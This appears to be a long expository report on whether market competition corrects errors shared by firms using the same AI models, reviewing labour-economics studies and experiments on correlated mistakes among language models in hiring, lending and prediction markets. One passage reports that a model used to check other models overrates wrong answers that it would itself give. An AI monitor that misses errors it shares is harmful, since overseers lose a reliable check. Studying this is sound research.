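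This reasoning builds on Waldman's *Job Assignments, Signalling, and Efficiency* (1984), where only the current employer sees how good a worker is and other firms judge her by her job. Suppose a firm hires foreign-trained people whom the shared model undervalues. The least able produces 14 an hour in a junior job. One woman produces 22, and would produce 24 in a senior job. Other firms won't offer any junior worker more than 14, because her employer would match the offer if she was worth it and let her go if she wasn't. The firm therefore pays the woman 14 and keeps 8. If it promotes her, other firms will assume she is at least as good as the weakest person it would promote, who produces, say, 20, so it will have to pay her 20 and will keep only 4. It therefore leaves her in the junior job, even though she would produce more in the senior one.

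Economists disagree about how general this is. Limor Golan found that the problem disappears if employers can match outside offers. Waldman and Zax (2014), in *An exploration of the promotion signaling distortion*, show that her result depends on ability making no difference in the junior job, and that firms still promote too few people when ability matters in both jobs. Perri (1995), in *The invisibility hypothesis and promotion efficiency*, concludes that firms promote everyone they should if they can cut wages and workers' skills are equally useful everywhere. Waldman found that the problem is also smaller when workers' skills are useful mainly to their current employer.

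When the hypothesis does hold, hiding talent prolongs the shared error. A promotion would appear on the woman's résumé, where every other firm's software could take it into account. Without one, her résumé looks much as it did when the model first undervalued her.

### Money and patience

A rival may be right and still run out of money before it can show that it is. Suppose the lender in the example spends 300 on screening, so that it expects to earn 260. It expects 54 defaults and loses money if there are 59 or more, which happens about a quarter of the time even if its signal works as intended and borrowers default independently. A recession is worse because many borrowers default at once. If every borrower's chance of repayment falls by five percentage points, the expected profit of 560 before screening costs becomes an expected loss of 580. The lender's backers can't easily tell whether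 a bad signal or a bad economy caused the losses. They may also have to wait to judge the lender, since the new banks Shaffer studied had their worst losses from the third year on.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described the general problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Professional arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money, and clients judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund spends 80 of its clients' money on an asset that is really worth 100. If other investors become even more pessimistic and the price falls to 60, the fund is down 25%. The asset is now a better bargain, but the clients withdraw half of what is left, and the fund has to sell half its holding at 60. When the price reaches 100, the clients have received 30 and then 50, so they have only broken even, although the asset rose from 80 to 100. Such withdrawals can leave arbitrageurs least able to correct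 prices when the error is largest, and arbitrageurs who expect them will bet less in the first place.

Some rivals must wait longer than others to profit from a shared error. An employer that hires undervalued people earns money every month while the error lasts. An investor who bets against loans that a shared model overrates makes most of the money when the loans go bad, and may have to pay to keep the bet open until then. A lender is in between, because it collects interest from the start but learns only gradually which borrowers will default.

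Even if a firm has plenty of money, its managers may not want to spend it betting against a shared error. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's model (*Herd Behavior and Investment*, 1990), able managers tend to receive the same information, while less able ones receive noise. If two managers make the same choice and it goes wrong, observers may conclude that both were able but unlucky, whereas a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent. So a manager may copy others even if his own information favors a different choice.

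When many firms use the same AI model, it is easy to tell what most of them would decide. A loan officer who approves someone the standard model rejected leaves a record of having overruled it, and will have to explain that decision if the borrower defaults. An officer who follows the model and turns away a good borrower will probably never hear about it, because neither the officer nor their superiors see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Owners who lend their own money don't have to worry about impressing an employer, but they usually have less to lend.

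## Tests of whether competition corrected human misjudgements

Competition has had decades to correct the prejudices and mistakes of human employers, so economists can study its effects. But they can't observe prejudice directly, and a pay gap between two groups may partly reflect skill differences missing from the data. Early comparisons of pay in concentrated and competitive industries gave mixed results. Many later researchers instead looked for events that made a market more competitive and checked whether the pay gap then narrowed.

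### Sudden increases in competition

For much of the twentieth century, US states protected local banks by limiting their branches and keeping out banks from other states. Most states lifted these limits between the mid-1970s and 1994, at different times, and borrowing became cheaper. *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America* (Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov, 2014) used the differences in timing to test Becker's model. Five years after a state lifted either kind of limit, people there were founding companies about 10% faster. The size of a state's racial wage gap didn't predict when it deregulated, which makes it less likely that some change in the labour market caused both deregulation and any later change in the gap.

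Levine and colleagues compared the pay of Black and white men with the same schooling and the same number of years since leaving school. To find out where prejudice was strongest, they compared the number of marriages between Black and white people in each state in 1970 with the number they would expect from the state's population. In the half of the states with the largest shortfall, the pay gap was 21% in 1976. Five years after deregulation, Black men's pay there had risen by about 7.5 percentage points relative to white men's, which closed about a third of the gap. In the other states the gain was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. (In an earlier version, *Racial Discrimination and Competition*, they put the reduction in the more prejudiced states at about a quarter.)

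The contrast between the two halves is the best evidence that competition was counteracting prejudice, but it depends on the method. When Levine and colleagues analysed all the states together, the gains were about 4.8 points in the more prejudiced states and 2.5 in the others. The marriage measure is also rough, as its correlations with white people's survey answers about race are only 0.31 to 0.36. Other checks support their interpretation. In the more prejudiced states, Black men's working hours rose, and their pay rose relative to white men's within the same industry and occupation, so they weren't just moving into better-paid work.

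New firms seem to account for 4 or 5 of the 7.5 points, and the rest may have come from other effects of better banking. The process was slow, since the number of new companies was still growing after five years, and about two thirds of the gap remained. The less prejudiced states also had a gap, of 15%, which new firms did little to close. Part of that gap may reflect differences in skill. But if some of it came from a belief about Black workers that most employers held, the founders of new firms probably held it too. Likewise, a start-up that buys the same screening software as other firms would make the same errors.

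Sandra Black applied the same idea to women's pay in industries that had faced little competition until trade or deregulation increased it. With Philip Strahan, she found that bank deregulation cut the extra pay that banks had been giving their staff. Men lost more of it than women, so the gender pay gap narrowed without women needing to get better offers. With Elizabeth Brainerd, she found that foreign competition also narrowed the gap in US manufacturing. Studies of trade and women's pay in other countries, including India, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan, have had conflicting results.

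A larger test comes from Brazil, where the government cut import tariffs by an average of 60% across sectors between 1990 and 1995. In most of the largest sectors, imports more than tripled by 2000. The tariffs were national, but the cuts affected towns full of protected factories much more than farming districts. Hirata and Soares (2019), in *Competition and the Racial Wage Gap*, compared 485 local labour markets, using census records of about two million male employees in 1991 and again in 2000. The average tariff cut in these areas, 9.7 points, was associated with an 18% smaller pay gap between white men and Black or mixed-race men of the same age and schooling. At that rate, a gap of 15% would have shrunk to about 12%.

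The racial pay gap stayed smaller until at least 2010, and it fell most where a few firms had dominated local industry, as Becker's model predicts. Before the reform, the gap had not been falling faster in the areas that later had bigger tariff cuts. Hirata and Soares can't rule out that the reform simply narrowed all pay differences, including racial ones. Later research on the same reform suggests that racial gaps narrowed among the best-paid workers but widened among the low-paid.

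In the US states, competition came partly from new local firms that could hire Black workers. In Brazil it came from imports, and the areas most exposed to them ended up with lower wages and fewer registered firms. The racial wage gap there probably narrowed because employers could no longer afford to pay extra for white workers. Lower profits would correct an error in a shared AI model only if they led employers to discover that the software was wasting money.

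### Whether firms that discriminate fail

Becker's argument also implies that firms that discriminate should be more likely to close. In 2004, the sociologist Devah Pager sent teams of young men with equivalent invented résumés to apply for low-paid jobs at New York City businesses. Each team had a Black, a white and a Latino member. Employers called back or offered a job to 31% of the white applicants, 25% of the Latinos and 15% of the Black applicants. For *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016), Pager checked which of 139 of these employers were still listed in a business directory in 2010. Of the 33 that had treated the Black applicant worse, 36% were no longer listed, compared with 17% of the others.

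That is about 12 closures out of 33, compared with about six at the lower rate, so the result depends on roughly six businesses. The difference remained when Pager controlled for size, sales and industry. But 61% of the employers were in retail, and the period includes the 2008 financial crisis, when a record number of firms failed. Pager warns that employers who hire on gut feeling may also make bad financial decisions, and concludes only that the kind of employer that discriminates is more likely to fail. Her caution seems right, especially as many of these jobs probably paid close to the minimum wage, so a rival could not have saved much by hiring the rejected applicants.

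*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) uses a much larger sample of firms, founded between 1978 and 2006, from Austrian administrative records. It treats a low share of women among a firm's first employees, compared with the industry average, as a sign of prejudice. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. Firms with the most women lasted no longer than those in the middle, which fits the idea that only strong prejudice costs a firm enough to close it. Firms that started with few women and survived went on to hire more of them. The published version also reports that firms that started with few women closed even faster in more competitive industries.

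A low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice. In an industry where half the workers are women, one in 16 start-ups with four employees will have no women by chance, and others may get few female applicants. Weber and Zulehner therefore tested whether the pattern was stronger in larger firms, where chance matters less. In their theory, discrimination can persist while the most prejudiced firms keep failing, because new firms don't know what their prejudices will cost them. Every year some prejudiced firms open and replace those that closed, so the pay gap survives.

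More profitable firms don't always displace their rivals quickly either. Pager describes a study of manufacturing plants by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, which found that plants employing more women made higher profits, especially if they had market power. But over five years, those plants didn't grow faster than others, and changes of ownership didn't favour them.

All these comparisons require firms that differ in how they treat people. If every business in Pager's sample had used the same screening tool that marked down Black applicants, she would have had no other group of businesses to compare them with. None would have been at a disadvantage to the others, and the tool's error would not have put any of them out of business.

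### Rice buyers with and without rivals

In a field experiment in Bangladesh, described in *Market Competition and Discrimination*, Siddique, Vlassopoulos and Zenou asked professional rice buyers to judge a rice competition. Each buyer rated the quality of rice samples and stated the most he would pay for them. The experimenters had randomly labelled the samples with farmers' names, some typical of the ethnic majority and some of a minority, so they could change the seller's identity while keeping the goods the same.

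The buyers rated the rice equally good whichever name it carried. But local buyers, who face little competition for a farmer's crop, offered 2.7% less for rice with a minority name. Wholesale buyers, who compete fiercely, offered the same price whichever name it carried. A second experiment and a survey showed no difference in prejudice between the two kinds of buyer, which suggests that competition kept the wholesalers from acting on their prejudice.

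The names were random, but whether a buyer was local or wholesale was not, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result. The offers were also answers in a contest, and buyers may behave differently in a real purchase. More importantly for shared errors, the buyers had judged the rice correctly, and the local ones offered less anyway. Under competition, a buyer who does this can lose the rice to another who knows it is worth more. But if all the wholesalers graded rice with one app that underrated a minority's variety, they would all offer the farmer the same low price, however many there were.

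### Workers whom nobody had tried

Employers can also misjudge workers because no one has hired them before. In 2010, employers on the online marketplace oDesk, most of them American, hired people around the world for remote work. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) invited nearly 10,000 people who were looking for data-entry work there at $3 an hour or less to apply for a ten-hour job. Most of them had never had a job on the site. Of those invited, 3,767 applied at $3 an hour or less, and she hired 952 of the applicants at random. She gave those who did the work a public rating from one to five, based on their speed, accuracy and punctuality. Half were eligible for a detailed comment if they scored at least four, while the others got at most a polite sentence.

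Pallais then followed everyone for two months, not counting the job she had given them:

| | Not hired | Hired, short comment | Hired, detailed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New workers who found a job | 12% | 30% | No clear further change |
| New workers' average earnings | $10 | $27 | No clear further change |
| Experienced workers who found a job | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

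One small job nearly tripled a newcomer's earnings, while experienced workers gained only when the comment gave employers new information. Among workers who scored four or five, later earnings fell by about $35 when the comment revealed that they had missed the deadline and rose by $24 when it revealed that they had met it.

The workers can't have learned much in less than ten hours. Other employers also didn't take the hiring itself as a recommendation. For nine to 11 days they could see that Pallais had hired these people but not how she rated them, and in the first week the workers found no more jobs than those she hadn't hired. They began to find more when the ratings appeared. It is therefore harder to profit by copying a rival's choices than the example of the second lender suggested, at least where outsiders learn only that someone made an offer.

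Pallais spent $16.64 on average to hire a worker, and over six months the workers she hired earned about $66 more than they otherwise would have. An ordinary employer would have paid a similar cost and received none of that benefit, because ratings were public and any other firm could hire the workers who did well. A worker might have been willing to pay to be hired, but oDesk didn't allow negative wages. In Pallais's model, this is enough to make firms hire too few newcomers, even if every firm is rational and nobody is prejudiced.

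Some established workers on oDesk had found a way to profit from this by running agencies that vouched for newcomers in return for a share of their earnings. Research by Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas found that agency members were much more likely to get a first job. Yet only 7% of the workers Pallais hired belonged to an agency, and most newcomers still had no job, although any arbitrageur could have found them.

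The workers' gains may have come partly at the expense of others who would have got those jobs. Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories and found that total employment rose and wages fell in the categories where she had hired most heavily relative to the rest. She estimates that the benefits to the whole market exceeded the costs, but this part of the study wasn't randomised and depends on her assumptions. It also concerns very cheap work that an employer can check in minutes.

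Here, public information corrected the employers' neglect, but it also removed a firm's reason to supply that information. By contrast, Milgrom and Oster's employers hide how good their workers are because secrecy protects their profit, and this preserves the error.

### Baseball's undervalued skill

A batter in baseball can reach base by hitting the ball or by waiting for four bad pitches, which earns a walk. Suppose two batters each come to the plate 600 times. One gets 150 hits and 50 walks, and the other gets 130 hits and 100 walks. The first has the higher batting average (0.273 against 0.260), the traditional measure, which ignores walks. But the second reaches base 30 more times and so makes 30 fewer outs, and a team has only 27 outs in a normal game.

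In *Moneyball* (2003), the journalist Michael Lewis described how Billy Beane, general manager of the Oakland Athletics, cheaply bought players whom other clubs undervalued. Oakland won 103 games in 2002 with one of the smallest payrolls in the major leagues. Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested Lewis's account using data on players' performance and pay from 1999 to 2004. They found that clubs mispriced some batting skills early in this period, and that managers who could produce and interpret the statistics profited from it.

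Baseball's mispricing of players is the closest human case to a shared model error, because many clubs made the same mistake about the same players. It also shows a rival profiting from the mistake and ending it. *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, a follow-up by Hakes and Sauer, summarises the 2006 evidence as suggesting that the mispricing shrank sharply as statistical knowledge spread through the clubs. Pay had moved noticeably by the 2004 season, a year after *Moneyball* was published, and later research found that the market had corrected by 2006.

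The size of the original mistake is less certain. In *Moneyball Revisited: Some Counter-Evidence*, Yashiki and Nakazono (2021) repeated the 2006 analysis to address a bias that they think earlier studies should have corrected. One club's success is also weak evidence by itself, since a team can win for many reasons.

Even so, pay could adjust within a few years for several reasons. Anyone could look up the walks and hits of players at every club. Undervalued players kept playing, so evidence about them kept accumulating. Runs and wins showed clearly whether a club had judged well, and clubs that had lost to a much poorer team had a reason to ask how it won. They could then read about the method in a bestselling book.

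Hiring and lending lack most of these conditions. A rejected applicant leaves no record of how well she would have done the job, and firms don't publish how well their employees perform. Even in baseball, public data weren't enough to correct the mistake. Clubs had counted walks for generations, but the price of walks changed only after someone had visibly made money.

The correction can also go too far and replace one shared error with another. Clubs learned from *Moneyball* to use the same statistics, and *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market* points out that if they come to overpay for on-base skill, a manager who ignores the analysis may have a temporary advantage.

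## Experiments on shared errors among language models

A firm that wants a second opinion on an applicant or a borrower can buy another developer's model. This helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. Researchers have tested whether models make different mistakes by giving many of them the same questions. They have also put model-based agents into small artificial markets to see whether the agents correct one another.

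### Whether another supplier's model makes different mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

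Helm's questions have four options, so two models that both answered wrongly would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they guessed at random. They chose the same one 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for guessing. Nearly every pair of models on Helm and every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than they would have by guessing.

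The most extreme case involved two models with no publicly known link, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X, from the AI company Writer. Both missed about 22% of Helm's questions, and on 99.9% of those they chose the same wrong answer. A customer who switched from one to the other would have kept nearly all the same errors.

On Helm, a pair's agreement rose by only about 2 percentage points if both models came from the same company, but by about 13 points if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, agreement rose by 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared underlying architecture and 5 for accuracy. In both cases, a firm gains less independence by switching from one leading model to another than by switching to a weak one, but few firms would want a weak model.

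Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and counted the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

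That 0.65 probably overstates how closely the models' errors are related. If the human rating of a résumé is too low, every model that rates it correctly will seem to have made the same mistake of rating it too high. Even if the human and the models all made independent errors of similar size, the measured correlation between two models' errors would be about 0.5.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a finer measure that accounts for each model's accuracy and the probability it gives to each answer. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The two studies aren't independent evidence, because both used Hugging Face's leaderboard data.

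The "oversight" in their title is the use of one model to check another. Kim and colleagues tested this by having one accurate model grade the others' answers. It gave less accurate models higher grades than they deserved, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. An employer that audits its screening software with a second model could miss shared mistakes in the same way.

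### How much agreement to expect from unrelated models

Guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two unrelated models that both miss it will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), not far below the 60% on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

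Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show how much depends on such choices. (Jo and Raghavan also worked on the pricing model in which firms gain from sharing errors, and Nikhil Garg co-wrote the leaderboard study.) Their main example is question difficulty. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each model is then right on 70% of all questions. An analyst who knew only this, and assumed the models' results were independent, would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. They will actually match on about 70%, even if neither model's result on a question affects the other's.

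To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used a standard model from educational testing, in which

chance of a right answer = σ(a × ability + d)

Here σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. When they applied this formula to the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement mostly shrank, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

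This doesn't settle the matter, because the analyst has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models in the pool, questions that those models all missed looked hard, and the models looked independent of one another. Their shared errors appeared as other companies' models joined the pool and got some of those questions right. The same happened with 40 random forests, a type of model, that predicted incomes from census data. Jo and colleagues also prove that a complicated enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that Helm's models may share few errors, or may be so alike that an analyst can't detect it from the data.

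The distinction matters less to a rejected applicant. Suppose five firms screen people with five models like those in the example, which misjudge 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. If the models' errors are independent once difficulty is fixed, all five misjudge about 5% of the hard cases and almost none of the easy ones, which comes to 2.5% of all applicants. If each model's 30% error rate applied equally to every applicant, the figure would be 0.24%. So about ten times as many people get rejected everywhere as the average error rate suggests, even without any "excess" agreement, and nearly all of them are hard to judge.

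A rival, however, needs to know why the cases are hard. If models misjudge foreign-trained applicants because they all learned from similar text, a model with different training might judge the same résumé correctly. If the résumé lacks the information anyone would need to judge the applicant, the rival will have to collect more.

The 60% figure also can't be applied to hiring. When the only answers are "accept" and "reject", two models that are both wrong about an applicant always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same applicants.

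### Simulated employers with real models

Kim and colleagues used their 20 models to simulate a market in which firms hire for the same job and each interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If all the firms use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms rank applicants at random, only 0.3% get none. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% got none, roughly the same share as if five or six firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of these people were surely unsuited to the job. Exclusion was somewhat higher when the firms used only one company's models or only the latest models, but the increase was small compared with the effect of all firms using the same model.

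In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one job. Firms hired the fewest top applicants when they all used the same model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They hired the most when they used the latest models, which were Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Nova Pro, GPT-4o mini and an October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet. Firms did worse with a random mix of models than with the latest ones, although the errors in the random mix were less alike. This counts against the idea that a rival can profit simply by choosing an unusual model, because a model whose errors are more independent may also be less accurate.

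Peng and Garg's predictions for applicants also held. When all firms used the same model, people who found jobs got ones they liked better. Sending 30 applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job when firms shared a model, but multiplied it by seven when firms chose at random.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested newer models and looked for the stage of training at which they become alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people want. Bone and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models: Nemotron Nano 3, Granite 4, Gemma 3, Olmo 3, Qwen 3.5, GLM 4, Ernie 4.5, Moonlight, Ministral 3 and Falcon H1.

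For each of 76 occupations, they invented job adverts and pairs of candidates, and asked each model which of the two to interview. They varied the name and graduation year of one candidate to suggest race, sex and age, and showed each model every version 20 times. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other person more than half the time. If every model had tossed a coin for each choice, about 0.2% of candidates would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained ones excluded 17.3%.

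Most of the increase seems to come from better judgement. Measures of how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the advert explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, compared with 9.3% for the base models. If several models recognise the weaker candidate, they will all reject that person. But the candidates are invented and never did the job, so nobody can check whether the rejected ones were weaker.

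The effect of age is harder to defend, because the same candidate did worse with an earlier graduation year. All ten post-trained models favoured younger candidates, by between 1 and 13 percentage points, and eight of them had shifted against older candidates during post-training. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. An employer could reduce this bias by switching to another of these models, but none would remove it. Bone and colleagues contrast this with human employers, whose discrimination varies widely from firm to firm.

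Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, report more reassuring results. They ran 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but people were rarely left with no recourse. Changing the prompt also somewhat varied a single model's predictions, so two firms that write their own instructions for the same model won't make exactly the same decisions.

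These results conflict less than they seem to, because the more models a researcher tests, the more likely it is that at least one will accept any given person. Suppose 45 of 50 models reject an applicant. She has some recourse, since the other five would accept her. But if she applies to five firms and each has picked one of the 50 models at random, all five will reject her 59% of the time. If most firms choose from the same few leading models, her chances depend on whether any of those models are among the five that would accept her.

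### Ten traders worth about 1.4

Shared errors would matter less if agents with money at stake corrected one another. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested this in a prediction market, where traders buy shares that pay out if a given answer turns out to be right. In their market, a formula sets the price of each answer from the number of shares sold so far. With q₁ shares sold in answer 1 and q₂ in answer 2, the price of answer 1 is

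e^(q₁/100) / (e^(q₁/100) + e^(q₂/100))

This lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as the market's estimate of the probability that answer 1 is right.

The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each started with $100, and they traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. A copy bet on its answer only if its confidence was higher than the price, and it bet more when the gap was wider. Winnings carried over from one question to the next, so traders that were right more often would gain influence, much as successful arbitrageurs do.

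The market gave the right answer 67.6% of the time (±5.2 points), compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone. The gap is within the margin of error, so the market was no better than one copy, but not clearly worse. In further runs with 5 to 40 copies, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%.

The reason is that the copies were wrong about the same questions. If N forecasters' errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of one forecaster. Averaging n independent forecasters would cut the variance to 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

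N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin and colleagues measured ρ for four small models. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, which makes ten of them worth 10 / 7.1, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ:

| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | What ten are worth | The most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
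| Copies of Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Copies of GLM-4 9B | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Models from different families | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Part of the correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. If two otherwise unrelated models each answer 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones correctly, their errors have a correlation of 0.30. Much of the 0.40 correlation between different model families may therefore mean only that some misconceptions are hard to avoid. This doesn't help a market that relies on the models' average, because the formula gives the same result whatever causes the correlation.

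Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a step in post-training that teaches a model to produce the kinds of answers that raters prefer. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. Developers are unlikely to give up a step that improves their models, and their customers probably wouldn't want them to.

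Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was about three points higher, which was within the margin of error.

The arbitrage argument relies on a trader with better information, and the experiment had none. The price formula shows what such a trader could do. Suppose nine copies are sure of a wrong answer and have bought shares until its price is 0.90, which leaves the right answer at 0.10. A better-informed tenth trader, 80% confident in the right answer, follows the market's betting rule and spends $70 on 241 shares, raising that answer's price to 0.55. This makes the right answer the favorite, but the copies are still sure of the wrong one. They can push its price back to 0.90 for about $171 of the roughly $740 they have left.

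The dissenter then makes a $171 profit, but the market still gives the wrong answer. If she keeps being right when the copies are wrong, her money will grow and theirs will shrink until she can hold the price where she thinks it should be. How long this takes depends on how often she and the copies disagree, and the copies are right on most questions.

### Models and people rewarded for being different

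To profit from a shared error, a rival has to choose differently from everyone else. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of choosing differently with a hiring example. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's AI agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both agents study the same documents, 69% of the people the firms hire are highly productive, compared with 73% if one studies CVs and the other studies cover letters.

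To see whether models can differ on purpose, Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 301 people and 16 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Phi and Qwen. One group simply gave an answer. A second group was told that it would earn a reward only if its answer matched that of another player, and a third only if the two answers differed. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

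| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive, since copies of a model agreed about half as often when they had a reason to differ. But they still agreed almost seven times as often as people did. The people could earn a real dollar, while the models received only an instruction.

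Results varied a lot by model. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time without a reward and 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ. Agreement between copies fell from 65% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 57% to 14% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Those two models reason in writing before they answer, which may help them differ, although Claude 4 Sonnet also does this and its copies still agreed 26% of the time.

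In the third group, most models sensibly aimed for an obscure answer in their written reasoning, but copies of one model tend to arrive at the same obscure answer. Telling the models that they were playing against an exact copy reduced agreement by only 2 points. Ballestero and colleagues reduced it more by asking each model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies then agreed 12% of the time and different models 3% of the time.

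So a firm can fairly easily make its AI agent behave differently from its competitors' agents, either by buying from another supplier or by adding some randomness. But any different answer wins in this game, while in hiring the answer also has to be better. An employer that hires at random from the people its rivals reject will mostly hire people they were right to reject.

### A freight market with prices and capacity limits

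Most of these tests leave out prices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market with prices in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. Fifty shippers, each run by a language model, hired trucks from 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each shipper saw the carriers' prices, capacities, specialties and customer ratings and named three in order of preference. If a carrier was full, the load went to the next one on the shipper's list.

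On the first day, between 14 and 37 of the 50 shippers made the most popular carrier their first choice, depending on the run. In the run where Ezaki and colleagues compared all three models, the same carrier was the most common first choice under each model. It was the cheapest of the established carriers with high reliability. On average, the three most popular carriers together received 79% of first choices.

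Price changes then spread demand across more carriers. Each day, carriers changed their prices by a tenth of the percentage gap between demand and capacity, so a carrier offered three times as much freight as it could carry would raise its price by 20% a day, up to a limit. A carrier that nobody hired would cut its price by 10% a day and after five days would reach a floor 37% below its starting price. In one run, the favourite hit the price ceiling by day 13, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had settled at 42%, compared with 18% if shippers had chosen at random.

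When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its position more slowly but ended up with about the same share. They conclude that capacity limits caused most of the dispersal and that prices determined how fast it happened. Slower price adjustment left shippers worse off, as the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and their gain from trade halved.

The favourite was popular for good reasons, so this was crowding rather than a shared error. Shippers came closer to an error with carriers that had few or no reviews. One such carrier was reliable 90% of the time but started with a rating of 0.25, based on four early reviews. Shippers tried it anyway because the popular carriers were full or expensive. It carried 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. Most newcomers in Pallais's online labour market did not get a similar chance, although many were willing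 to work for very little.

A worker whom every employer's software underrates is in a weaker position than this carrier. The carrier could cut its price at once, and every shipper saw the new price before choosing. Screening software usually receives no such offer from an applicant. Hiring does have capacity limits, since a popular candidate can take only one job, so employers will consider lower-ranked applicants when workers are scarce. Borrowers have no such limit, so lenders have less reason to try someone new.

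How concentrated demand became depended on the model, but mixing models did not clearly reduce it. With Claude, the top three carriers received 25% to 31% of shippers' first choices at the end, however many carriers were available. With GPT, this share rose from about 30% with ten carriers to 43% with 20, and with Gemini it reached 51%. When Ezaki and colleagues divided the shippers among the three suppliers, the share was 41%, compared with 46% for GPT alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The models had the same favourite carrier, so mixing them didn't spread the early demand.

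Better ratings made no detectable difference either. Shippers were about equally concentrated whether they saw live ratings, ratings frozen on the first day or each carrier's true reliability. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day did help. It cut the top three carriers' share to 29% and doubled shippers' gains, because shippers stopped sending loads to carriers that were already full. This result gives some support to Baek and colleagues' similar proposal that hiring platforms reveal how many firms are interviewing each applicant.

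### Trading algorithms that learn the same caution

In the freight market, shippers lost money by crowding together, so they had a reason to move apart. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes traders that make money from behaving alike. These traders are reinforcement learning programs, not language models. They try out strategies and keep those that have earned the most.

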